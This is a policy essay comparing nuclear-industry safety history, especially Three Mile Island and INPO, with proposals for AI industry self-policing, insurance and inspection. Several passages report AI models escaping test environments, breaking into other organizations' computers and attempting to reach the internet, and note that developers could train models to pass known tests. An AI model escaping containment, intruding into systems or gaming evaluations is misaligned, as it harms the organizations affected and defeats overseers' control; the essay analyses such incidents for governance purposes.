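On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama held a lighted candle near a gap in a wall to check for air leaks, which was the normal practice there. The draft pulled the flame into foam sealant and started a fire that burned for about seven hours and destroyed about 2,000 electrical cables. The fire disabled several safety systems at once, including all the emergency cooling for one reactor and part of it for another. The operators kept both cores cool by other means, no radiation escaped, and nobody was hurt.

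After an electrician's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, an NRC review group concluded that the plant's several layers of protection had worked. Daniel Ford thought the fire might have refuted the industry's claims about safety. The review group also found that staff had little training in firefighting, that telephones had failed, and that the county sheriff had not heard about the fire until it was over. The NRC wrote new fire rules, but Walker notes that the agency concentrated on design, materials and equipment. It did not treat the failures in training and communication as problems that other plants might share. Four years later, poor training and poor emergency planning were among the main problems at Three Mile Island.

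The regulators moved fastest when they had a physical defect to point to. In early 1975, days after it opened, the NRC ordered 23 reactors to shut down for inspection because a utility had found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of a plant in Illinois. More theoretical problems waited longer. In December 1972 the AEC's advisory committee had listed 22 unresolved safety questions that affected many reactors. By early 1974 the AEC had settled five and added 11:

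22 − 5 + 11 = 28

The NRC inherited 34 of them a year later. By early 1979 it had a broader list of 133 tasks, 20 of which it considered potentially significant for plants that were running or about to start.

None of these warnings led to an organization like INPO, partly because most of them turned into arguments about what the government should require, and the utilities mainly wanted to keep the requirements down. The remedies were also mostly changes to equipment, such as fireproof seals, which a utility could install without monitoring other companies' control rooms. Dunn's 1978 memorandum did concern operators, but the utilities never saw it. Until 1979 they had little reason to think that another company's operators could ruin them.

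### Asilomar and the rules on recombinant DNA

Biologists did adopt lasting rules after a warning. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks better. Some of the signers wanted to do such experiments themselves. Scientists appear to have observed the pause.

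In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

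The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Institutions had to set up committees to oversee the work, and scientists who broke the rules could lose federal money. Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, lost research grants after he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

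The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, though most of these companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules and passed none. The NIH later relaxed the guidelines as experiments continued without any known harm. The original fears were probably exaggerated, so Asilomar is good evidence that a warning can produce rules, but not that the rules prevented a disaster.

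Several things made agreement easier than it was for reactors. The field was small, and hardly anyone in it had a commercial interest yet. Laboratories that handled dangerous microbes had already developed containment methods. The organizers kept biological weapons and broader ethical questions off the agenda. The scientists also wrote the first version of the rules themselves, and they could not resume their experiments until they agreed on one.

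Even so, Asilomar did not produce a body like INPO for biology. Local committees reviewed proposed experiments, but no team from rival laboratories visited every year or two to watch people work and grade them.

### Focusing events, attention cycles and policy windows

Political scientists have used the idea of a focusing event to try to explain why some alarms change policy and others fade. According to Petridou, Sparf and colleagues in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of greater harm. The actual or possible harm is concentrated in one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. People who want change can then argue that the event would not have happened "if only" somebody had acted.

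Three Mile Island fits this definition well. Davis-Besse in 1977 was just as sudden and revealed the same danger, but the public hardly heard of it. The cooling tests became known through leaks and hearings over many months. The Browns Ferry fire is a harder case because it met most of the definition and received national coverage but had much less effect. Petridou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell in advance whether an event will have a substantial effect on the political agenda. The idea is therefore more useful for describing past events than for predicting the effects of new ones.

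Birkland's *After Disaster* compares Three Mile Island with the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. The spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil cleanup laws. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. This is a fair description of Congress, where the House rejected a moratorium within eight months of the accident, but less so of the industry, which did not need Congress's permission to set up INPO.

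Anthony Downs proposed in 1972 that public attention goes through a cycle. People become alarmed about a problem and enthusiastic about solving it, then realize what a solution would cost and gradually lose interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this on 2,071 changes to federal organizations between 1933 and 1982. The changes did come in waves. More than half of those to energy agencies, for example, came after 1970. The busiest periods came during or immediately after the peak of public concern.

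They also found that activity did not fall back to its old level after the peak. Governments replaced organizations more often than they abolished them. Congress, for example, turned the AEC's regulatory staff into the NRC. An organization has a budget, employees and people who depend on it, so it can survive after the public has lost interest. INPO is private, so it was not in their data, but it has also lasted. The utilities announced it three months after the accident, while people were still frightened, and it still inspects plants 47 years later.

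John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, summarized in *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), explains more of the nuclear history. According to the theory, major change becomes possible when people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution is available, and policymakers have the motive and opportunity to adopt it. These moments are short, and most pass without major change. Good solutions take a long time to develop, so somebody usually has to prepare them before the problem gets attention.

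In early 1979 fault-tree analysis was a discredited method, but within months inquiries into the Three Mile Island accident were recommending that the NRC use it more. By 1982 the agency's chairman considered it important for licensing, new rules and inspections, according to the NRC. Similarly, the House had rejected mandatory state emergency plans by a wide margin shortly before the accident, but the NRC required them in 1980. INPO's founders could quickly adapt the idea of inspection teams, which the navy had been using since about 1966, though they had no complete plan ready.

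The earlier warnings were therefore not wasted. They produced methods and proposals that officials could use when the accident gave them a reason to.

### What an accident supplies

An accident gives people facts they can agree on. In 1976 an NRC engineer, Robert Pollard, resigned and told a television audience that it would be a matter of luck if the Indian Point plant near New York City never had a major accident. The NRC investigated and concluded that his colleagues had considered his concerns and disagreed. A viewer had no good way to judge who was right. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the commission and Rogovin's group largely agreed about the causes.

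Investigators can also name a cause that other companies recognize in their own operations. Many utilities trained their operators much as Metropolitan Edison did. They could see what the accident had cost and imagine paying it themselves.

An accident also sets deadlines. The Kemeny Commission had six months, and the NRC had stopped issuing licenses, so a company with a nearly finished plant could not wait for the argument to end.

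| Alarm | What people agreed on | Who had already lost something | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tests and hearings, 1971–1973 | The model's results, but not what they meant for a real reactor | Nobody | A stricter federal rule and a weaker AEC |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | The value of the method, but not the numbers | Nobody | A method that regulators took up after 1979 |
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | What had burned, but not how close the plant came to a meltdown | One utility | Fire rules |
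| Asilomar, 1975 | That the risks were uncertain | Scientists who had paused their work | Federal guidelines and local committees |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The main causes | One utility, with others fearing the same | INPO, emergency plans and new rules for control rooms |

The disagreement between Peterson and Pigford showed that an accident does not settle everything. People can also sometimes get these advantages without an accident. Before Asilomar, the scientists imposed a burden on themselves by stopping work, and the planned meeting gave them a deadline.

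### The cost of waiting

The most obvious cost of waiting for an accident is the accident. INPO's first annual budget was $11 million, and Three Mile Island cost at least $1 billion. At a rate of one such accident in every 400 reactor-years, the reactors then running would have had one about every five and a half years, at an expected cost of at least $180 million a year. An earlier INPO would have covered its budget by preventing

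$11 million ÷ $180 million ≈ 6 percent of them

This leaves out what plants spend following INPO's advice, which is much more than INPO's own budget. Even so, the utilities could probably have justified such a body years earlier on financial grounds alone.

Reforms that follow an accident also tend to fit that accident. After Three Mile Island, plants installed better valve indicators and studied small leaks. These changes were sensible, but they did not help anyone notice acid eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse. Warnings can mislead in the same way. The cooling hearings concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak that the operators made worse.

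The most serious objection to waiting is that some accidents do not allow a second attempt. Three Mile Island was bad enough to frighten the utilities and mild enough to leave them in business. Nobody can arrange for the first big accident to be like that. Suppose that one serious accident in ten is so bad that there is no recovering from it, and that an industry needs three accidents before it reforms. The chance that at least one of the three is beyond recovery is

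1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The first accident alone carries a 10 percent risk. For a technology that could do irreversible harm on a very large scale, that is a strong argument for acting on warnings, even though many will be false.

### Accidents that left no institution

This comparison probably exaggerates how often accidents lead to reform. INPO, Responsible Care, WANO and the Center for Offshore Safety all followed disasters, but people study those disasters partly because of what came afterward. If there were 100 comparable disasters and only these four led to industry bodies, 96 percent of the disasters would have produced none, even though every industry body in the comparison followed a disaster.

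In January 1961 an army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. In October 1966 some of the fuel melted at Fermi 1, a commercial reactor near Detroit. Utilities formed INPO after Three Mile Island, but they had formed nothing like it after either of these accidents or after the Browns Ferry fire.

The history of warnings is also incomplete. If people act on a warning and nothing goes wrong, historians have no disaster to write about, and critics can say the danger was never real. Asilomar became famous, but other precautions may have worked without anyone outside the field noticing. These cases are therefore not enough to estimate how much more likely an accident is than a warning to produce a lasting institution.

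### AI in 2023 and 2026

The alarm about AI in 2023 came from warnings. Experts disagreed about the danger, no company had suffered a large loss, and no deadline forced a decision. The open letter that March asked for a pause, as Berg's had in 1974. But Berg and his colleagues did such experiments themselves, and the NIH could later withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. In 2023 no major AI developer stopped, and nobody had comparable power over them. The companies founded the Frontier Model Forum within four months, about as quickly as the utilities announced INPO, but they gave it no power to inspect them.

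By 2026, alarm about AI came from incidents as well as warnings. AI models had broken into other organizations' computers, so there were events to investigate and at least some facts that companies did not dispute. But the damage was limited and most of the fear was still about what more capable models might do, which makes the situation closer to the Browns Ferry fire than to Three Mile Island.

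*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "warning shot" to mean a major AI accident short of an existential catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 were probably too small to meet that definition. Much of the change after Three Mile Island came from the NRC and the utilities, although the essay presents the accident as a case in which the public successfully demanded legislation. Anyone planning for an AI accident should therefore pay as much attention to regulators and companies as to Congress.

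After Browns Ferry in 1975, the NRC concentrated on cables and seals. OpenAI similarly responded to its own incident in 2026 by concentrating on containing its models. Both responses were reasonable, but neither required a company to let its competitors see how it works. The White House Accord goes further on paper, because it calls for outside auditors and now has deadlines. However, the deadlines were negotiated with officials, who can extend them, and companies can release models without satisfying the auditors.

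Competing companies did not accept inspection by one another because of a warning alone in any of the cases here, but there are too few cases to conclude that this cannot happen. Kingdon's theory suggests that plans drafted now could matter a great deal if a serious AI accident happens, because officials will have little time to develop new ones. But the first plan available may not be the best, as the oil industry found with the safety center that its trade association set up quickly after Deepwater Horizon.

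## Whether INPO is a fair model for AI industry bodies

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article from October 2026, Bhardwaj writes that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another". Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential, but wants the companies to act before they lose credibility or face legal consequences. Bhardwaj sees the nuclear industry as a blueprint.

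In his study of INPO, Rees called utilities "hostages of each other" because one utility's accident could damage the others. Bhardwaj also uses the phrase to describe a race. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and if one releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, others may take that as permission. AI companies probably face both pressures. INPO is a good model for them only if they can fear a rival's accident more than they fear falling behind that rival.

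Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems (it did not fund the research), had made a more detailed case in December 2025. A careless developer could ruin the whole industry's reputation while bearing only part of the cost, so each company will tend to take too little care. Well-meaning developers would still have a problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model is

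1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

With three developers, the risk would be about 6 percent. It grows with the number of developers, even if all are equally careful, unless they check one another's conclusions.

Trout thinks the companies therefore need to police one another or at least share what they know, and that the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Trout proposes a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, the developers would jointly own the insurer, as the utilities own NEIL, and it would inspect the industry.

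### Why a former head of INPO had doubts

In slides for a 2015 talk on why INPO works and why others cannot replicate it, Ellis listed several ways the nuclear industry differs from others. A single event had transformed it. Utilities were regional and competed less, though Ellis added that this was changing. Their technology was essentially identical, and they had no trade secrets to protect. Companies in medicine, oil refining and oil exploration had all looked into the INPO model.

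Ellis also credited a single strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory in practice. Lee could speak for the other utilities partly because Duke was not trying to take their customers. It is hard to think of anyone at an AI company whom the other companies would trust to speak for them.

People in finance have considered the idea too. Banks share a fate, since the failure of one can bring down others, and they can often spot a dangerous new product before a regulator does. Ellis discussed it with a group that included the economist John Taylor and the former secretary of state George Shultz. According to a Hoover Institution summary, the group saw competition, trade secrets, complexity and a lack of unity as obstacles. It was more hopeful about stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a crisis, because one body could keep the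 models and other resources that everyone needed. AI companies face all four obstacles, and they could also use a shared collection of tests.

A more recent objection is that self-regulation is weak. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI models in use, such as filtering their output or checking who the customers are, by how useful each would be to four kinds of authority.

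| Who is in charge | Controls that would be central |
|---|---|
| Cloud and other platforms that run the models | 10 |
| A national regulator | 7 |
| Countries acting together | 5 |
| The AI companies themselves | 1 |

The exception was letting outsiders see a model's written reasoning, which companies can choose to do but which would be hard to specify in law. These ratings are one person's judgment, and nobody checked them independently. Ansari also defined self-regulation to exclude independent auditors and certifiers, and accepts that including them could improve self-regulation's rating. The result is therefore a good argument against relying only on AI companies to police themselves, but a weaker one against the INPO model, because INPO has never worked alone.

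Comparing AI with nuclear power can be useful despite their differences. AI is a general-purpose technology, digital and hard to detect, and experts disagree more about its risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It argues that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. For INPO, that requires examining each condition it depended on.

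### When it pays to police a rival

A company that helps to prevent a rival's accident avoids some damage to itself, but it may also give up the customers it would have gained from the rival's misfortune. Suppose that policing lowers the yearly chance of an accident at the rival by *p*. Let *L* be what that accident would cost the company, *G* what the company would gain from it, and *C* the yearly cost of policing. Policing then pays if

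*p* × *L* > *C* + *p* × *G*

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Utility | AI company, serious accident at a rival | AI company, catastrophe at a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in yearly risk (*p*) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| Loss from the accident (*L*) | $3 billion | $3 billion | $20 billion |
| Gain from the accident (*G*) | $0 | $2 billion | $0 |
| Expected loss avoided (*p* × *L*) | $30 million | $30 million | $40 million |
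| Cost plus gain given up (*C* + *p* × *G*) | $20 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Does policing pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the middle column, the utility and the AI company stand to lose the same amount, but the AI company has no reason to act because it could win its rival's customers. The risk of a catastrophe does give it a reason, because governments might shut down the whole industry and leave no customers to win. AI companies therefore have the strongest reason to police one another over the worst dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and much less reason to do so over failures that would only embarrass a competitor.

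Sharing the cost also helps. If four companies split the $20 million, each pays $5 million. The company's total cost in the middle column then falls to $5 million + $20 million = $25 million, which is less than the $30 million it expects to save. But a company that inspects others must also let them inspect it, which could expose its secrets. Policing no longer pays if the company values the secrets it might lose at more than $5 million a year.

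The size of *L* is very uncertain. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima, and the big nuclear accidents strengthened antinuclear movements as far away as Germany and Switzerland. Nothing comparable has happened in AI, but Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, thinks it could. He warns in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026) that companies under commercial pressure are releasing products before they fully understand the flaws, and that a disaster could shatter confidence in the technology, as the burning of the *Hindenburg* shattered confidence in airships in 1937.

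Governments already seem to treat the companies as a group. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments, but Google, Nvidia and xAI made the same promises at the White House. Investors also have reason to worry about a catastrophe. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 warned them that AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to nuclear-news' *The Superintelligence Racket* (2026), in which Alberto Toscano argues that the companies' warnings and their pursuit of profit have become the same enterprise. A company has to list serious risks in a prospectus whatever its motives, so the warning shows that Anthropic's shareholders knew about the danger, but not that the company would spend money on a competitor's safety.

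AI companies would worry less about being hurt by one another's accidents if they expected the government to rescue the industry. Trout points out that governments increasingly regard AI as vital to the economy and national security, and might support the industry after a disaster instead of shutting it down. Utilities had less reason to hope for that in 1979, when some members of Congress wanted to halt reactor construction.

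Shared fate can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, they settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear companies, which wanted to avoid more bad publicity. An AI body whose members fear for their common reputation would face the same temptation, so it would need some members or overseers from outside the industry.

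### Technology, secrets and good practice

Ellis's point about identical technology is somewhat overstated. Utilities bought their reactors from four different American manufacturers, and INPO handled this by telling them what to achieve rather than how. AI companies' controls also vary. Ansari found that Amazon sells a configurable filter for model output, OpenAI offers a free one that customers have to call separately, Anthropic filters on its own servers, and Google lets customers adjust its filter by type of harm. A rule written for one filter would not fit the others, but an industry body could still ask every company to show that its filter stops a given kind of request.

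AI companies' models are still similar enough that one company can learn from another's problems, so the companies have good reason to share incident reports even if they never agree on common designs.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Engineers on loan to INPO go home knowing how other plants work, and an AI engineer who spent a year inspecting competitors would likewise go home knowing their training methods. Hatz describes research by Ding on nuclear safety cooperation between the United States and its rivals. It found that sharing more complex technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

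AI inspectors could avoid some of this. To check whether a test environment is secure, they would need to see the network, the permissions and the logs, but not the data or methods that produced the model. They could also be permanent employees of the body, with a waiting period before they could work for a developer. The body would then lose some of the credibility that INPO gets from borrowing working operators.

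The companies also disagree about what good practice is. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations published a letter in favor of open-weight models. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Four days after the letter was published, employees of frontier AI companies published another, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures. A company that thinks openness makes AI safer and one that thinks it makes AI uncontrollable would find it hard to agree on how to grade a developer that releases its weights.

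INPO started with operations, where experienced people could usually recognize good work, so its members did not need to agree on everything about nuclear power. AI companies could similarly begin with practices that are hard to object to, such as logging what a model does during a test, keeping test systems off the internet and making sure somebody checks the alarms.

Ellis called INPO's evaluations an "open book quiz", because the utilities helped write the criteria and knew them in advance. That works well for procedures, because a company that improves its record-keeping to pass an inspection has still made a real improvement. It would work badly for tests of AI models, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to give the right answers without making it any safer. An AI body would have to publish its standards for companies and keep many of its model tests secret.

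### What counts as an AI incident

Nuclear plants must by law report certain listed events, and scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) are easy to count. AI has no equally clear definition of an incident, so one company may call a model's attempt to reach the internet an escape while another treats it as an ordinary bug. Some cases are still fairly easy to define. If a model enters another organization's computer without permission, that is an incident, whatever its developer thinks about the long-term dangers of AI.

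Comparing companies would be harder than collecting their reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A reports 12 escape attempts in 60 million tasks, and company B reports 3 in 5 million:

A: 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2 per million tasks

B: 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 per million tasks

Company B looks better on the raw count but three times worse on the rate. Even the rate could mislead, because a company with poor monitoring would miss most of its incidents and appear safe. The meaning of "failure" was similarly unclear in the nuclear database that INPO took over in 1982, so the lack of a perfect definition is no reason to wait. INPO-style screening requires only enough agreement to identify the important cases, much less than a published league table would require.

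Ansari draws another lesson from aviation, where investigators are independent of both the airlines and the regulators. Citing work on European AI law, Ansari recommends separating incident reports from legal liability, because companies may otherwise suppress the reports. INPO partly achieves this separation through confidentiality. An AI company worried about lawsuits would probably want legal protection before it described an embarrassing escape to its competitors, and only a legislature could reliably provide it.

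### An insurer that can say no

Through NEIL, INPO can impose a financial penalty that does not depend on its members' goodwill. AI companies face no equivalent. Startups and large insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb have begun to cover some failures of AI products, but Trout notes that these policies are for small and medium accidents. Insurers usually exclude catastrophes they cannot price, and the largest technology companies can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent and is unlikely to restrain it.

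Trout's proposed law would apply only to the few companies at the frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or a chemical or biological attack, and could not use a captive insurer. Trout expects insurers would refuse to offer much more than $500 million on their own. The government could therefore encourage the companies to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price, if they did not.

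For policies of a few hundred million dollars, Trout expects yearly premiums of about 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. If the upper rate also applied to a $2 billion policy, a company would pay

$2 billion × 10% = $200 million a year

If a good inspection report earned a hypothetical 20 percent discount, the company would save $40 million. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to nuclear-news, so the saving would be about 0.002 percent of its value. A discount that small would not persuade a company to delay an important model. An insurer's refusal to cover the company could, but only if the law stopped uninsured companies from operating.

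The nuclear record gives some support to Trout's preference for a mutual. Before Three Mile Island, utilities bought liability cover from an ordinary insurer that specialized in nuclear power, and they shared liability under the Price-Anderson Act. Neither arrangement prevented the accident. Shared liability required owners to pay only after an accident, and they set up neither a mutual nor an effective inspector until 1979. Owning a mutual, NEIL, and paying its premiums in advance seems to have made them more attentive, but the accident had also frightened them, so the two effects are hard to separate.

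Any AI insurer would have trouble setting prices, because there are almost no past catastrophes to learn from and most people who understand the technology work for the AI companies. Trout replies that an insurer can set conditions without knowing the exact risk, much as cyber insurers require extra login checks. That is reasonable for known dangers but helps less with dangers nobody has thought of. Trout acknowledges that such dangers have caught insurers badly unprepared, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did.

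The amount that insurers can cover is also limited. Trout puts the maximum for commercial insurers at about $20 billion, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the federal cap on nuclear liability, which limits what a company has to pay but not the damage it can do.

### Who could stand behind an AI body

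INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom had little effect until the NRC closed the plant. No American agency can close an AI company's data center if its staff ignore alarms. In *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, Steinbock (2026) says the White House Accord means little without enforcement and asks who will police companies that are supposed to police themselves.

The threat of stricter rules can also push companies to take self-regulation seriously. That threat was growing in 2026, but it was vague. In September, after AI models had carried out cyberattacks, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Conley, 2026) reports that critics replied that Congress should take charge, and that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Utilities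 in 1980 already faced many new NRC orders, whereas AI companies could only guess what Congress might do.

Courts could provide some of the enforcement that AI industry bodies lack. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner was liable for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs did not carry one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. An AI company could likewise lose a lawsuit for ignoring a sensible precaution that its competitors also ignored. Even a voluntary standard might acquire legal force this way, because the victim's lawyer would have an easier case if an industry body had recommended the precaution.

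Trout points out that if courts judge companies against the industry's usual practice, a single insurer for the whole industry has a reason to keep standards modest, because raising them would make its members easier to sue. Trout would therefore make companies liable for certain harms whether or not they had been careless. Courts also normally act only after somebody has been harmed, which is too late for the worst accidents.

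The companies that run the largest clouds could act sooner. Ansari gives the example of Google's cloud, which screens images that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse material, in addition to Anthropic's own filters. It also requires 60 days of logs for certain models. So one AI company already imposes some safety conditions on a competitor's products, without a new law. Extending this to dangerous capabilities would give an AI body a penalty quite like NEIL's, since most developers need somebody else's data centers. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI, so a smaller developer that they cut off would reasonably suspect them of protecting their own sales.

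### When safety saves money

Some AI safety work pays for itself, as avoiding scrams did for nuclear plants. Business customers want software that does not delete their files, and a company that finds a flaw before release avoids an expensive repair. Trout therefore sees little need for government to intervene over ordinary product failures, where customers can often tell which products are reliable.

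Rare catastrophes are different because a company could spend heavily on containing its models for years without its customers noticing any benefit. Its competitors could also copy the results of its safety research, so it would pay the whole cost and keep only part of the gain. This is an argument for funding such research jointly, which a mutual insurer or industry body could do.

Utilities could also recover many of their safety costs through their rates. AI companies have no guaranteed return, and according to nuclear-news neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that it can reliably make a profit. A month's delay could lose them customers and make it harder to raise money. The fall in scrams is little evidence of how companies would act under that pressure, because having fewer scrams was also good for business. A closer comparison is Davis-Besse, whose owner put off a costly inspection.

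### Outsiders and antitrust law

Together, INPO and WANO cover nearly every reactor operator in the world. An AI body that left out foreign companies and developers of open-weight models would cover a much smaller part of the risk. These outsiders could cause an accident that damaged the members' reputations, and the members would have no way to inspect them.

An industry body could invite the developers of open-weight models to join and could examine their models before release, but it could do little afterward. Ansari points out that when someone runs a model on their own computer, there is no platform that could monitor it or shut it off. Even an NRC for AI would have this problem, which is a reason not to rely on any organization that supervises only the original developer.

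Foreign companies would need a different arrangement. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) shows that operators from rival countries can review one another's plants, but they formed it only after Chernobyl, and it still depends on national regulators. Steinbock thinks the White House Accord has made international oversight of AI even harder.

Antitrust law limits what the American companies can do together. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that if the government accepts that superintelligence threatens humanity, it will have to exempt the largest companies from antitrust law so that they can stop competing, which they already want to do. Trout, by contrast, suggests that a government insurance mandate could protect companies that cooperate on safety from antitrust law.

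Doctorow's suspicion applies most strongly to an agreement to slow down, since competitors who jointly hold back their products can also keep prices high. It applies much less to an agreement to warn one another about security flaws, because helping everyone fix a fault does not reduce competition, though companies would still have to be careful about what they discussed. An AI body could therefore start sharing incident reports with little legal risk and leave any agreement on delays to a public agency, or at least seek the agency's approval first.

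### INPO compared with FINRA

Hassabis and the companies planning SAFA took FINRA as their model, which suits an industry of rivals better than INPO does and solves some of the problems INPO would have in AI. FINRA's members compete for the same customers, but the law requires them to obey it, so it does not need to shame their chief executives.

FINRA would be a poor model for inspecting AI companies. It mostly checks whether brokers have followed rules, and officials have had decades to learn which rules matter. In AI, nobody can yet write rules that reliably separate a safe company from an unsafe one. INPO's inspectors watch people work and look for good practice beyond what the rules require.

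| | INPO | FINRA | What would suit an AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 22, with few secrets from one another | More than 3,000 competing firms | A small group, as in INPO, with the rivalry of brokers |
| What holds them in | Insurance, peers and the NRC | A legal requirement to join | A legal requirement, since a rival could gain by leaving |
| Standard | The best performance so far | Rules that the SEC approves | Rules for agreed minimums, and best practice for the rest |
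| Inspectors | Permanent staff and engineers on loan | Its own staff | Mostly permanent staff, to protect secrets |
| Results | Private | Public disciplinary decisions | Private technical details and public conclusions |
| Appeals | Informal | To the SEC and the courts | To a public agency, especially for small competitors |

A body that combined INPO's curiosity with FINRA's legal powers would also inherit some of their weaknesses. FINRA and the SEC both missed the Stanford fraud, and INPO and the NRC both missed the acid at Davis-Besse, so adding a supervisor does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem.

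### What AI companies could copy now

Incident sharing is the easiest part of INPO's model to transfer. It requires a common form, secure communication, a few experienced people to decide what matters, and someone to check whether other companies have acted. Competing banks already exchange information about cyber threats through a joint center, which Trout cites as a useful partnership between government and industry. The Frontier Model Forum's members could add whatever is missing to their existing agreement.

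The companies could also start inspecting one another's operations on a small scale. Inspections inside a company are especially valuable because some of the danger arises before a model goes on sale. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, to speed up their own research, while regulators see nothing. Tests before release would miss whatever happened in those months. Inspectors who watched the staff at work and read the logs might notice it, though INPO's visits to Peach Bottom show how easily staff can behave well for a week when they know inspectors are coming.

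AI companies could not reproduce other parts of INPO on their own. A poor grade would have little effect without an insurer or agency that could act on it. No private body could reach every foreign or open-weight developer, and none could safely promise its members immunity from antitrust law or lawsuits.

Voluntary inspections before Congress acts could still yield lessons for a later regulator. If a few companies let the same team examine their test environments in 2027, they would learn which criteria work, how to protect secrets and how often inspectors find problems the company had missed. The companies would have to record the results candidly, including any recommendation a member refused to follow, because those refusals would be the clearest evidence of which powers the regulator needed.
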